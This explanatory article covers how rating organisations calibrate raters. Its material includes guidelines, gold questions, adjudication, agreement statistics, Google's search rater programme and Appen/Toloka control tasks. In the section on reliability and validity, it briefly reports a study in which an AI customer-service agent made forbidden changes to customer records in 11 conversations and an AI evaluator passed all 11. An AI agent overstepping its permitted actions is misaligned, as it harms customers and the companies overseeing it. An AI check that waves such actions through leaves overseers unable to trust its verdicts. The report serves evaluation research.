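# Rater Calibration: Guidelines, Gold Questions, Adjudication and Feedback

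## What rater calibration is and how agreement is measured

Rater calibration is the work of getting different people to give the same item the same rating. Search companies pay raters to judge the quality of results, and examination boards pay them to mark essays. AI companies pay them to score a model's answers, and often train later models on the scores. All these employers want a score to depend on the item, not on who rates it. The literature also calls raters annotators, labellers, coders, assessors or markers.

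Suppose two raters score the quality of the same article about back pain from 1 to 5. The first checks the medical claims, finds them correct and gives it a 4. The second gives it a 2 because it doesn't tell a reader in pain what to do. Both read carefully, but they disagree because nobody told them whether quality means accuracy or usefulness, and more effort won't make their scores agree.

### The procedure from guidelines to revision

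The remedy begins with guidelines, which contain written rules, definitions of each point on the scale, and examples. One rule might cap an article's score at 2 if it makes a false medical claim, and another might allow an accurate article more than a 3 only if a reader could act on it. In *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026) recommend that at least two experts use a draft to rate 40 to 50 articles independently, measure their agreement, discuss the disagreements, revise the definitions and then rate again. In their experience, two rounds are usually enough. They also recommend an "I don't know" option, so that raters don't force an ambiguous article into a category that doesn't fit.

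New raters then take a qualification test on the guidelines, and only those who pass do paid work. In a calibration round, they score the same items separately, compare scores and discuss the differences. The two readers of the back-pain article would find out in this round that they had been answering different questions.

During live work, the organisation mixes in gold questions, which look like ordinary items but have correct answers fixed in advance. It may retrain or remove a rater who gets too many wrong, though how much a few gold questions can show about one rater is a separate statistical problem. When raters disagree about an ordinary item, adjudication turns their conflicting ratings into one final rating, through a senior rater's ruling, discussion among the raters, or a majority vote. Supervisors give feedback by telling raters where and why their answers differed from the gold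 or adjudicated answer. If the same dispute keeps coming back, the guidelines are probably at fault, and the organisation revises them.

Alim, Tamim and colleagues followed most of this sequence in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (September 2026). They had 14 native speakers of Bangla label about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments from the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh as positive, neutral or negative. The guidelines had rules for sarcasm, rhetorical questions, religious expressions and emoji. Raters read the post above each comment but labelled only the comment. For example, "Ah, what a matter of pride!" sounds positive until one reads the headline above it, which is about a prime minister's former servant who had become hugely rich.

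To qualify, a rater had to reach a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. All 14 passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81. Gold questions made up 2% of the live work. If the raters shared the comments equally, each labelled about 28,500 over eight months and answered about 570 gold questions. Anyone who fell below the required agreement had to stop, retrain on the kind of comment that had caused the disagreement, and qualify again. The team also reviewed the affected batches and relabelled comments where necessary.

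Two raters labelled each comment, and they agreed on 78.4%. The remaining 43,000 or so went to a group of ten senior validators, who sent 3.1% of them on to a panel of three. For each adjudicated comment, the team logged both original labels, the raters' stated confidence, the validator's decision and the final label. Two validators who had taken no part in adjudication then relabelled 2,000 comments without seeing the final labels, and matched them 94.2% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved rhetorical questions or emoji, which had already been identified as difficult in the pilot. Alim and colleagues had frozen the guidelines after the pilot, which kept the rules the same for every comment but meant that lessons from the adjudication log could not be applied until the next project.

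### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the number of items to which two raters gave the same rating, divided by the number of items they both rated. It is easy to understand, but chance matches can inflate it. Artstein and Poesio give two reasons in their 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. First, raters match by chance more often when there are fewer categories. If they choose at random, they agree half the time with two equally likely categories and a third of the time with three. Second, chance agreement rises when one category is much more common than the others. If 95% of items belong to one category, two people labelling at random in those proportions will agree on 90.5% of them. Artstein describes an extreme case, a search for a rare kind of phrase that accounts for about 200 of 19,000 words. Two raters could each mark 200 words, with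 none in common, and still agree on 98% of the text.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write Ao for the observed agreement and Ae for the agreement expected by chance. Then:

κ = (Ao − Ae) / (1 − Ae)

The top of the fraction is how far the raters' agreement exceeds chance, and the bottom is the most it could exceed chance. For a yes/no question, Ae is the product of the two raters' shares of yes answers plus the product of their shares of no answers. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative when raters agree less than chance would predict.

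Take two batches of 100 articles, with two raters answering yes or no to the question of whether each article is useful.

| | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 80 | 43 |
| Both no | 5 | 42 |
| First rater yes, second no | 8 | 8 |
| First rater no, second yes | 7 | 7 |
| Raw agreement | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.31 | 0.70 |

In batch A, the first rater says yes 88 times and the second 87 times, so chance agreement is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or 0.7812. The raters' agreement exceeds chance by 0.0688 out of a possible 0.2188, so kappa is about 0.31. In batch B, they say yes 51 and 50 times, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.35 / 0.50, or 0.70.

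The raters disagree about 15 articles in each batch, so the whole difference comes from how common each answer is. In batch A, 20 articles were rejected by at least one rater, but only 5 of them were rejected by both. That should worry an employer who wants to find the bad articles, and the raw agreement of 85% doesn't show it.

Kappa depends on the mix of articles in a batch as well as on the raters, so these results don't show that the raters in batch A are worse. The same two raters could produce both tables if each were right about 92% of the time, on good and bad articles alike, and their errors were independent. On average, they would produce the table for batch A if 95 in 100 articles deserved a yes, and the table for batch B if half did. This is why Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, warn against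 comparing kappa values across studies.

Real ratings behave the same way. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, asked three evaluators to classify 57 clinical trials. On whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities, all three agreed for 84% of the trials, yet kappa was 0.042, because nearly every trial had randomised individuals. On whether a trial was of good quality, where the answers were more evenly spread, agreement was 87% and kappa 0.735. The first of those kappas had a confidence interval running from −1 to 1, so it carried no information at all. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and kappa came out as 0.00 both times. (When everyone gives every item the same answer, the formula is zero divided by zero, and 0.00 is just a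 way of filling the cell.)

A reported kappa is also worth checking against the raw agreement. Alim and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.73 and raw agreement of 78.4%. With three labels in roughly the proportions of their finished dataset, 78.4% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.66, and no distribution of the labels would raise it above about 0.69. They may have averaged over pairs of raters in a way that explains the gap. The lower figure is still respectable, but readers who compare datasets by their overall kappa should know that it can be unreliable.

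### Other statistics, and where the cut-offs come from

Cohen's kappa handles two raters and unordered categories. Many projects have more raters, ordered scales, or missing ratings because no rater scored every item. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these measures, recommends matching the statistic to the data. Krippendorff's alpha takes any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings and can treat a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. The intraclass correlation, used for numerical scores, estimates how much of the variation comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. It has separate versions for one rater's score and for the average of a panel. Both the choice of statistic and the use of single grades or averages affect the reported figure. On one project's scale of 0 to 4, *Rubric-Calibrated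 Preferences* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.571 for a single rater's grades and an intraclass correlation of 0.802 for panel averages.

Gwet's AC1 is meant for lopsided answers like those in batch A. It has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes/no question, the estimate is 2π(1 − π), where π is the raters' average share of yes answers. This estimate shrinks as one answer becomes dominant. AC1 is 0.81 for batch A and 0.70 for batch B, the reverse of their order under kappa.

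AC1 is not always appropriate, although Zec and colleagues conclude that it might be. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that AC1 uses a different model of chance and can be positive even when raters answer at random from the same lopsided proportions. For example, two people who each say yes to a random 87.5% of articles, without reading any, will agree on about 78% of them and have an AC1 of about 0.72. Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main statistic before seeing the results, and reporting raw agreement and the frequency of each answer beside it.

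The choice of agreement statistic can decide whether a calibration meeting appears to have worked. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports a study in which two raters judged whether an AI customer-service agent had complied with company policy in 120 recorded conversations. Their raw agreement was 0.650. They met once, agreed on a rule (judge the final outcome and ignore missteps that the agent corrected), and independently rated all 120 again. Raw agreement rose to 0.742 and AC1 rose from 0.315 to 0.595, but kappa fell slightly, from 0.317 to 0.306. Under the new rule both raters answered "compliant" more often, which raised kappa's estimate of chance agreement from about 0.49 to about 0.63 and offset the gain in raw agreement. Im had committed to reporting both AC1 and kappa before the study began, so neither was selected after seeing the results.

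Cut-offs for kappa have the same problem. The best-known scale, which Landis and Koch published in 1977, labels a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 "fair" and one of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", so agreement between the two imaginary raters above would be fair on one batch and substantial on the other. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary. Boudoua and colleagues call 0.6 acceptable and, in the same paragraph, recommend 0.8 as the minimum acceptable value.

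Reidsma and Carletta's *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008) traces the figure of 0.8 to a 1980 remark by Klaus Krippendorff about content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. He had observed that correlations between hand-coded variables tended to be insignificant when reliability fell below 0.8. Language researchers adopted the number for a different purpose, training software on the labels. To test that use, Reidsma and Carletta generated data with known correct labels, corrupted the labels to imitate rater error, and trained a neural network on the result. Random errors did little damage even at low kappa. But when the simulated rater overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and then scored well against test labels containing the same mistake. Where the real pattern in the data was weak, this could happen even with kappa above 0.8.

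### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the consistency of ratings across raters and occasions. Validity is how well the ratings measure what they are supposed to measure. According to Artstein and Poesio, reliability is necessary for demonstrating validity but does not guarantee it, since two raters can share a prejudice and both be wrong.

In Im's study, an AI model read customer-service conversations and gave each a pass or fail. It was highly reliable, giving the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice about the same conversation, but it was worthless as a check on record changes that policy forbade. The agent had made such a change to a customer's records in 11 of the conversations that the human raters examined, and the model passed all 11.

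Raters can also agree for bad reasons. James notes that tight deadlines push them towards superficial judgements, which may raise agreement. Low agreement sometimes reflects legitimate differences of opinion, and people disagree about how far calibration should suppress them.

### The kinds of evidence about calibration

Organisations' own documents, such as guidelines, protocols and the appendices of dataset papers, can show what the rules were but seldom what effect they had. Alim and colleagues describe their pause-and-retrain procedure clearly, but they had no group of raters working without it, so its effect on the labels is unknown.

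An employer can use statistical theory to work out how much they could learn from a given number of ratings or gold questions, provided that raters err in the way the theory assumes. The example of the two people who are each right 92% of the time assumes that their errors are independent, but real raters who have misread the same rule will make the same errors.

To test whether training or feedback improves ratings, an experimenter has to randomly assign some raters to receive it and others to go without. An effect found this way is hard to attribute to anything else, though a gain on a short task may not last through months of work. Before-and-after reports are weaker evidence of cause. Im's two raters met, changed a rule and then judged the same 120 conversations again, so familiarity with the conversations may have contributed to the rise in raw agreement along with the meeting.

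Examination boards keep records of the same markers over long periods. These records can show whether a marker's severity (a stable tendency to score lower than others) persists after training, and whether markers drift, applying the scale differently over time. Raters' own accounts include details that employers leave out of their documents, such as whether anyone had time to read the guidelines or had learned to recognise the gold questions. The raters who talk to researchers and journalists are not a random sample, so their accounts are better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens.

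## Google's search rating programme, from its documents

The two readers of the back-pain article disagreed because one took quality to mean accuracy and the other took it to mean usefulness. Google avoids much of that confusion by asking its search raters for two separate ratings. A Page Quality rating measures how well a web page achieves its own purpose, whatever anyone searched for. A Needs Met rating measures how well a search result serves someone who typed a particular query. The rules for both are in Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), a public 182-page document dated September 11, 2025, which most people call the Search Quality Rater Guidelines. It was still current in April 2026, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026).

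### Rating on behalf of other people

Each rater rates for a locale, a combination of language and region such as English (US) or Hindi (IN). Google tells raters to represent the people who live there, and to keep their own opinions, preferences, religious beliefs and political views out of their ratings. Raters who don't know the language and region well enough are supposed to tell their employer.

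Raters are asked to judge whether people in their area would find a page helpful, rather than whether they like it themselves. Two raters with opposite tastes could therefore give the same answer, but they could still disagree because neither has surveyed the population and each has to imagine what people would find helpful. Most of the document is meant to reduce this guesswork.

Locale matters more for some ratings than for others. If a Hindi speaker in India types "ronaldo" in Latin letters, Google wants raters to prefer a Hindi page about the footballer to an English page with similar content, since few of these users could read the English one. For Page Quality, raters ignore where a page comes from, so an American rater has to hold British sites to the same standards as American ones.

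### Page Quality

Raters assess a page in three steps. They first work out its purpose, and rate the page Lowest if its real purpose is to harm or deceive people. They then look for potential harm, and rate the page Lowest if it is harmful, untrustworthy or spammy as the guidelines define those words. If the page passes both checks, they rate how well it achieves its purpose.

The order resolves some disagreements in advance. For example, a new citizen's inspiring post about voting for the first time could deserve the top rating. But if the post gives the wrong election date, Google wants it rated Lowest, however good the rest is, because somebody could miss the vote.

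The scale has nine possible ratings: five named points (Lowest, Low, Medium, High and Highest) and a halfway position between each adjacent pair. Standards are strictest for topics Google calls "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL), where bad information could damage someone's health, finances or safety, or society as a whole. To identify these topics, a rater can ask whether a careful person would seek out experts to prevent harm, or whether most people would be content to ask a friend. Evacuation routes for a tsunami clearly qualify, a weather forecast might, and a list of music award winners almost certainly doesn't.

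In the third step, raters consider the effort, originality and skill that went into the main content, and its accuracy if the page is meant to inform. They also judge whether the page deserves trust. Experience, expertise and authoritativeness can support trust, and Google abbreviates the four as E-E-A-T, but they can't replace it. (Google's example is a financial scam by a very experienced scammer.)

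Google requires raters to research a site's reputation for every Page Quality task. It instructs them to search for the site's name while excluding its own pages, then read what journalists, experts and customers have written. One example in the guidelines is a shop selling children's climbing frames that looks respectable, but reviews and a news article show that it took people's money and sent them nothing. Two raters who went by appearances would have wrongly agreed that it was a decent shop, so the research serves validity at least as much as agreement.

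Some rules serve only to make raters agree. A rater who can't decide between two Page Quality ratings must choose the lower one, and a rater who can't decide among three must choose the middle one. If two raters both hesitate between Medium and High, they will both choose Medium, though neither understands the page any better. Choosing the lower rating also makes the programme slightly harsh in close cases.

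Raters who truly believe that a page is High or Low quality for a reason missing from Google's guidelines may rate it that way and explain why in a comment. This probably reduces agreement somewhat, since one rater will use the exception where another follows the written criteria. It also lets raters catch kinds of bad pages that Google hasn't thought of yet.

### Needs Met

A Needs Met rating depends on what the query means. Google sorts the possible meanings by how many users intend them. The dominant interpretation, if there is one, is what most users mean, and a common interpretation is what many or some users mean. Fewer users intend minor interpretations, which raters must divide into reasonable and unlikely. The last category is "no chance" interpretations, which almost nobody intends.

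For American users, the dominant interpretation of "apple" is the computer company. The fruit is a common interpretation, and a city of that name is an unlikely minor one. "Mercury" has no dominant interpretation. The planet and the chemical element are both common, an insurance company and a maker of boat engines are reasonable minor interpretations, and a British aircraft from the Second World War is an unlikely one. There is no chance that a user searching for "hot dog" means an overheated pet.

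The scale then combines the interpretation with the helpfulness of the result:

| Rating | When a rater should give it |
|---|---|
| Fully Meets | The user clearly wants one specific result, and this is it |
| Highly Meets | Very helpful for a dominant, common or reasonable minor interpretation |
| Moderately Meets | Helpful for one of those interpretations |
| Slightly Meets | Less helpful for one of those, or helpful for an unlikely minor interpretation |
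| Fails to Meet | Unhelpful to all or almost all users, for example because it is off-topic |

Google reserves the Fully Meets rating for results such as the Amazon website for the query "amazon", or a restaurant's correct phone number for someone who asked for it. The query "knitting" can't have a Fully Meets result, because some people want patterns and others want videos.

An excellent page about Mercury boat engines can earn Highly Meets for the query "mercury", even though most people who type that word have no use for the page. Google reasons that users want different things from the same query, so a good set of results should include something for the smaller groups of users.

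The rating therefore depends heavily on whether the rater considers an interpretation reasonable or unlikely. A very helpful page gets Highly Meets if the interpretation is reasonable, but Slightly Meets, two named grades lower, if it is unlikely. The guidelines don't give figures for how many people intend each interpretation, so raters have to work it out with a little web research and common sense. Google advises them to lean towards treating an interpretation as reasonable, but two conscientious raters could still disagree about the boat engines.

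When raters use Google for their research, they mustn't assume that the top results show what the query means, or rate a page highly because it ranks well. Otherwise they would only be confirming the search engine's existing rankings.

### One result, two ratings

One of Google's own examples is the query "how many octaves on a guitar". The result is a box on the search page that gives the number of octaves on a piano, with a link to a page about pianos.

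For Needs Met, the rater starts with the query. The user wants a single fact about a guitar. The text inside a box like this should always play a large part in the rating, and this text is about the wrong instrument. The right rating is Fails to Meet, even though the linked page is good.

For Page Quality, the rater has to ignore the query and open the linked page. The page is meant to inform people about pianos, and nothing about it is harmful or deceptive. A mistake about octaves is unlikely to hurt anyone, so the stricter standards for health or money don't apply. The page has plenty of helpful content, and Google judges its E-E-A-T to be medium to high. Google's answer is a range from Medium+ to High.

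The two scales let each rater record both that the page is excellent and that it is useless as an answer. On a single scale, one rater could have given this result a high mark for the page and another a low mark for the answer.

The range also complicates measuring agreement. Medium+ and High are neighbouring positions on the slider, and Google accepts either. If one rater chooses Medium+ and another chooses High, raw agreement counts this as a disagreement, even though both rated the page correctly. Krippendorff's alpha would be a fairer measure because it can treat small differences as less serious than large ones.

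The two ratings aren't fully independent. For the query "symptoms of dehydration", an article that is on topic but untrustworthy and possibly harmful gets low ratings on both scales, since bad medical information doesn't help anybody. The exception is when someone is clearly looking for a particular website. Google thinks a search engine should take them there even if the site is terrible, so that result gets Fully Meets.

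### Worked examples and released tasks

Words such as "effort" and "satisfying" are too vague to mark the boundary between Medium and High. Examples make it clearer, and Google tells raters to study them to help calibrate their ratings. Many include a link to a saved image of the page, a suggested rating and an explanation.

One series of examples consists entirely of broken or missing pages. An empty page on a site with hundreds of similar pages that show only advertisements is rated Lowest. An empty page on an otherwise working newspaper site is Low, because the fault is probably temporary. A plain error message that links back to the shop's homepage is Medium, and one with useful tips and a search box is High. An error page with an original cartoon, from a publication known for its cartoons, is Highest. A rater who meets another error page can ask which of these five it most resembles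 instead of rating it from scratch.

Examples go out of date, so Google uses saved images and warns that the information was accurate only when it added them. Correct answers can change too. Someone searching for "iphone" wanted the first model in 2007 but probably the iPhone 13 in 2022. An organisation that hides old examples among raters' tasks as gold questions would have to keep checking that its answers were still correct.

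The guidelines also let raters release a task if they lack the expertise to judge it, and the examples include queries about patterns of cortisol secretion and about a programming library. This is similar in purpose to the "I don't know" option that Boudoua and colleagues recommend, but raters who wrongly believe they understand a topic will keep the task. Google may ask for more details from raters who release a lot of tasks, which could discourage abuse but might also discourage raters from admitting that they lack expertise.

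### How the guidelines changed

Google used to keep its rater guidelines secret. Google's *General Guidelines Version 3.27* (2012) has "Proprietary and Confidential" at the top of every page and is public only because somebody leaked it. Google released an abridged edition in 2013 and the full text in 2015. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026), a short news article, attributes the decision to publish to repeated leaks. Pandu Nayak, a vice president of search at Google, gave a different but compatible reason when he testified in 2023 that the company wanted to be transparent and to show website owners what it was looking for.

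A rating that was correct under the leaked 2012 edition can be a mistake under the 2025 rules, even for the same query and page. In 2012, the second-highest rating, Useful, was for pages that were very helpful to most users, and raters had to mark a page down if it served only a minor interpretation of the query. One example of a minor interpretation was an insurance company called Mercury. Under the 2025 rules, an insurance company is a reasonable minor interpretation of "mercury", so its page can get Highly Meets.

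The main changes of recent years were these:

| Edition | Main changes |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | YMYL focused on topics where accuracy prevents significant harm, with a new table of examples |
| December 2022 | Experience added to expertise, authoritativeness and trust |
| November 2023 | Simpler definitions of the Needs Met scale, and newer examples |
| February 2024 | Updated characteristics of untrustworthy pages |
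| January 2025 | Low and Lowest sections aligned with Google's spam policies, and more guidance on minor interpretations |
| September 2025 | Updated YMYL definitions and more examples |

Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters guidelines updated today* reproduces the change log for July 2022, when the guidelines had 167 pages. Fiercesite's *Google's 2023 Search Quality Rater Guidelines Update* mentions the addition of experience, and the change log in the current edition lists the other changes.

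Several of these revisions followed changes elsewhere in the company. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025) links the early 2024 edition to Google's March 2024 spam update. The January 2025 revision aligned the instructions on low-quality pages with Google's spam policies and lengthened the document from 170 pages to 181. The September 2025 edition added examples of AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above some search results. Google called this revision minor, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples*.

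In a public overview of the programme, Google says it sometimes expands a section of the guidelines or adds examples to address a problem it has found in Search. It cites the more detailed examples of low-quality pages that it added in 2017. Nearly every entry in the logs also includes some maintenance, such as replacing outdated examples or fixing typos.

Some changes make a rule more definite. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*, the old definition of YMYL topics about society ended with "etc". The new one names election and voting information, so raters no longer have reason to disagree about whether it covers a page on how to register to vote.

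*Search quality rater guidelines update* (Tucker, 2023), written on behalf of Google's search quality team, announced that Google had simplified the Needs Met definitions. None of the change-log entries since September 2023 mentions disagreement among raters or gives a figure from before or after a revision, although confusion among raters would be an obvious reason to simplify a scale. Google may well track disagreement privately.

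### The raters and the 0 to 100 score

The best public account of what happens to the ratings comes from Nayak, who testified for Google in the US government's antitrust case against the company. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023), he put the number of raters at about 16,000 or more worldwide. Search Engine Land's *Google updates its search quality rating guidelines*, an older, undated report, gives a figure of over 10,000. The raters don't work for Google directly. Search Engine Roundtable calls them third-party raters, and the guidelines refer them to their "employer/company" with any problems.

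New raters have to read the guidelines, which Nayak said were 160 pages long, and take a test on them. In 2012 Google graded the test only on the ratings candidates selected and didn't require them to explain any, so a candidate could pass by choosing the right ratings for the wrong reasons. Google doesn't disclose the pass mark in these documents.

Much of the work is testing proposed changes to the search engine. Google shows raters two sets of results for the same query, one from the version under test, and they judge how well the pages in each set match the query. The 2025 guidelines describe task pages with a left and a right side, where raters also mark duplicate results. Because raters judge both versions by the same rules, Google can see whether the change helped without having to decide how good a search engine should be.

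Google pools raters' judgements of the results for a sample of real queries into an information satisfaction score, or IS, which runs from 0 to 100. It combines the ratings for each query, then combines the queries into a score for the whole sample. The score reflects both relevance and reliability. Nayak admitted that it was hard to explain what one point meant. To illustrate, Google had worked out that removing Wikipedia from the index would lower the score by about half a point. Google sets goals every year for improving this score and a separate page quality score.

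If half a point is a big difference, the ratings have to be numerous, because individual ones are nowhere near that precise. Suppose that each rating, on the same scale of 0 to 100, has a random error of about 20 points. The average of 10,000 independent ratings would have an error of about 0.2 points, and the difference between two such averages an error of about 0.28. That isn't quite enough to detect the loss of Wikipedia with confidence. With 40,000 ratings on each side, the error in the difference falls to about 0.14, and half a point stands out clearly. (These are made-up figures, as Google hasn't published the real ones.)

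Mistakes that all raters share don't shrink in this way, but some do little damage. If the rule about choosing the lower of two ratings makes everybody slightly too harsh, the scores for both versions of the search engine should fall by about the same amount, so the comparison between them is still valid. A shared mistake is more harmful when it favours one version. If raters overvalue long, earnest articles, a change that promotes such articles will raise the score, and collecting more ratings won't reveal the problem.

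Revisions to the guidelines could also change the score. A page that served a minor interpretation in 2012 can now get a higher rating without having improved. Google could correct for this by having raters rejudge old results under the new rules, but Nayak didn't say whether it does. Comparing scores under a single edition is safer than comparing them across several years.

Google has an enormous supply of click data, but it uses raters to judge quality because, Nayak said, people click on bad pages with irresistible headlines. When Google makes small improvements in page quality, its experiments on live traffic tend to show slightly worse results. In such cases Google goes by the raters' judgments, a choice that depends on what it means by quality and can't be settled by the data. Nayak called the guidelines Google's "product spec", a statement of what Google wants Search to be.

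Google has also checked its raters' score against how much people use Search. Nayak described experiments based on the theory that people return more often to a search engine that helps them. Usage rose and fell with the score, and the relationship was roughly linear over the range Google tested, though its analysts warned that it might not be linear outside that range. Nayak found the result remarkable because users don't know that anything has changed.

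That is evidence of validity, because the people searching had never heard of the score. However, it comes from a Google executive in Google's defence, and the company kept the size of the effect confidential. The finding is also about the pooled score, so a great many individual ratings could still be poor, as long as their errors cancelled out.

### What one rating can do to a page

Google tells raters that no single rating can directly affect how a page appears in Search or move it up or down. Ranking pages by ratings wouldn't be feasible because people could never rate every page on the web. According to the guidelines, ratings are used to measure how well search engines work and to help improve them by providing examples of helpful and unhelpful results.

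A machine-learning system needs examples of that kind. Nayak told the court that Google mostly wrote its ranking formulas by hand until 2015, and that it has since relied much more on systems that learn from data what a relevant page looks like. One of them, RankEmbed, turns queries and documents into points in a mathematical space and places each document near the queries it answers. Nayak discussed the raters' role in measurement, but Judge Amit Mehta, in his September 2025 remedies ruling in the same case, identified raters' scores as one of the two main sources of data behind RankEmbed, along with records of searches.

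The assurance and the ruling are compatible. When Google trains a model on ratings, each rating is one of a great many examples that slightly adjust the model's settings. The model then scores pages that no rater has seen. A rater who fails the guitar result doesn't demote the page about pianos, because the search engine doesn't look up that rating when it ranks pages. But if thousands of raters mark down pages that share a feature, the model can learn to rank such pages lower everywhere.

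This is also why a website owner can't use the guidelines as instructions for ranking well. In May 2026, John Mueller of Google said that they aren't a guide to ranking, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. The guidelines describe a good result to raters, but the ranking systems have to find one using several hundred signals, such as the words on a page and the links to it.

Using ratings for both purposes carries the risk that Reidsma and Carletta found in their simulations. If Google trains a model on ratings and then uses ratings made under the same guidelines to decide whether the model is an improvement, a mistake in the guidelines can affect both the training and the evaluation. The usage experiments offer some protection because they don't depend on what raters think.

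### The resolving stage

In 2012 Google had a formal adjudication procedure, which it called the resolving stage. According to the leaked edition of its guidelines, a group of raters rated each task independently in a system named EWOQ. If their ratings differed by a wide margin, which the guidelines don't define, EWOQ returned the task to the same raters.

The task reappeared on each rater's home page, highlighted in yellow. Raters could now see one another's ratings, spam flags and comments, with the time of each. Raters were identified only as Rater 1, Rater 2 and so on, so nobody could defer to a colleague's reputation. They had to revisit the task, read the comments, and either confirm or change their rating. If anyone acted on the task later, even after the group had agreed, it appeared in bold and everyone had to look at it again.

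A sample screen in the guidelines shows why this could be useful. Five raters had judged a page for the query "icq", the name of a messaging program, on behalf of Ukrainian users. One thought the page was relevant and free of spam, and another couldn't get it to load. Two had found hidden pornographic text and links, and one of those two added that the page had tried to download spyware. The rater who saw nothing wrong may have applied the rules correctly to what was visible. Discussion could tell that rater about the hidden content, rather than talk them into an opinion.

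When some raters saw spam and others saw a page that didn't load, Google told the second group to update their browser, look at the page's source code or turn off JavaScript, and try again. If they still found no spam, they were not to report any. Raters who had found spam were to keep that rating even if the page no longer loaded the next day. Both instructions direct raters to rely on what they saw rather than defer to the majority.

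Moderators monitored the discussions, pointed out useful comments and left tips, but they didn't always give the answer. In one sample exchange, a rater had given a wine website the top rating, Vital, which Google reserved for pages such as official ones. The moderator asked only whether generic subjects could have Vital results. In another, a moderator urged the raters to settle their disagreement as soon as possible, and an administrator suggested checking for hidden text. One rater then found some and changed their rating from "didn't load" to spam.

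Raters had to give reasons and sources in their comments, explain what they thought the user wanted, and cite the version and page number when they quoted the guidelines. Google discouraged remarks such as "Sorry, I missed that", but it welcomed short confirmations from raters who were keeping their rating. New raters had to comment on every task of this type for their first three weeks, before they knew whether anyone would disagree, which left a record of their reasoning for other raters to examine. Google also expected the discussions to teach raters to recognise spam.

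The weakness of the resolving stage is that ratings stop being independent once raters can see each other's. A rater who disagrees with four others may change their rating because the four have found hidden text, or because that is the quickest way to clear a yellow task. The final ratings would look the same in both cases. Separating these explanations would take experiments on adjudication, because Google's instructions can't do it. Agreement after the resolving stage would therefore be poor evidence that the guidelines were clear.

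Google's current guidelines don't mention the stage for resolving disputed tasks. The appendix on the rating system, now called the Evaluation Platform, tells raters to read the instructions, fill out the task, check their work and submit it. Comment boxes remain, but the appendix doesn't mention moderators, other people's ratings or the return of disputed tasks. For Page Quality, Google tells raters not to struggle, but to give their best rating and move on.

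Google may still adjudicate disputes between raters. Many tasks have their own instructions, which aren't in the public document, and Google could settle disputes without involving the original raters. It could also leave them unsettled, since a score that averages many ratings doesn't need a final verdict on every page, and disagreement only makes the average less precise. Adjudication matters more when someone uses each rating on its own, for instance as the answer to a gold question.

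EWOQ must have compared the raters' first, independent ratings to identify which tasks to send back. Those ratings would be the best evidence of whether well over a hundred pages of rules make people agree, but no agreement rate for Google's search raters appears to be public. The current guidelines also don't specify how many people rate each result, or whether Google checks raters with gold questions.

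## What hidden gold questions can measure

Appen and Toloka, two companies that organise rating work for clients, have published their rules for gold questions. Appen calls them "test questions" and Toloka calls them "control tasks", but the two systems work in much the same way.

### From choosing items to removing raters

In the tool described in Appen's *Guide to: Test Questions in Quality Flow*, clients convert items from their own dataset into test questions, so the questions look like the rest of the work. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends 50 to 100 test questions per job. They should be easy enough for anyone who follows the instructions but hard enough to catch people who don't. For yes-or-no questions, about half the answers should be yes.

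The even split matters because raters can do well on a lopsided set without looking at the items. Ipeirotis (2011) describes a rater who sorted websites into two classes, G and X, and marked almost all of them G. This rater labeled 99.9% of the G sites correctly, but only 0.8% of the X sites. If nine sites in ten were G, the rater would score about 90% on gold questions picked at random, but only about 50% on an even mixture.

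Someone then has to decide the correct answers. Appen asks clients to write a reason for each answer, citing the instructions. If an item is partly subjective, clients can accept several answers, such as both "slightly positive" and "highly positive" for the mood of a tweet. Toloka's *Search relevance evaluation manual* suggests that members of the client's team try the control tasks, to check that the guidelines are enough to determine the answers. In *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on software that writes image captions in a chosen style, the researchers started with items they considered clear examples. They revised or dropped the few that raters kept getting wrong, and added items on which all three raters had agreed.

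Raters meet the gold twice. Appen begins with a quiz made up entirely of test questions, and those who pass go on to paid work. Appen's *Quality Management* describes pages of 5 to 10 items, each with one test question that the rater can't identify. Toloka's manual sends search raters through training tasks with explanations, then an exam of ten tasks, then the paid work. It recommends that control tasks make up 10% to 20% of a small batch. (Another page from Toloka calls 30% a good share, while warning that more control tasks can make the labelling more expensive.)

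Raters who miss a test question on Appen normally see the right answer and the reason for it. This feedback teaches them, but it also reveals which item was the test, so clients who suspect raters of sharing answers can turn it off. Each rater sees a test question only once, which limits how much work one person can do on a job. If a job has 100 test questions, uses ten in the quiz and makes one of the ten items on every page a test question, a rater can complete 90 pages, or 810 real items. Appen's newer tool lets clients lift the limit, but the work beyond it contains no test questions.

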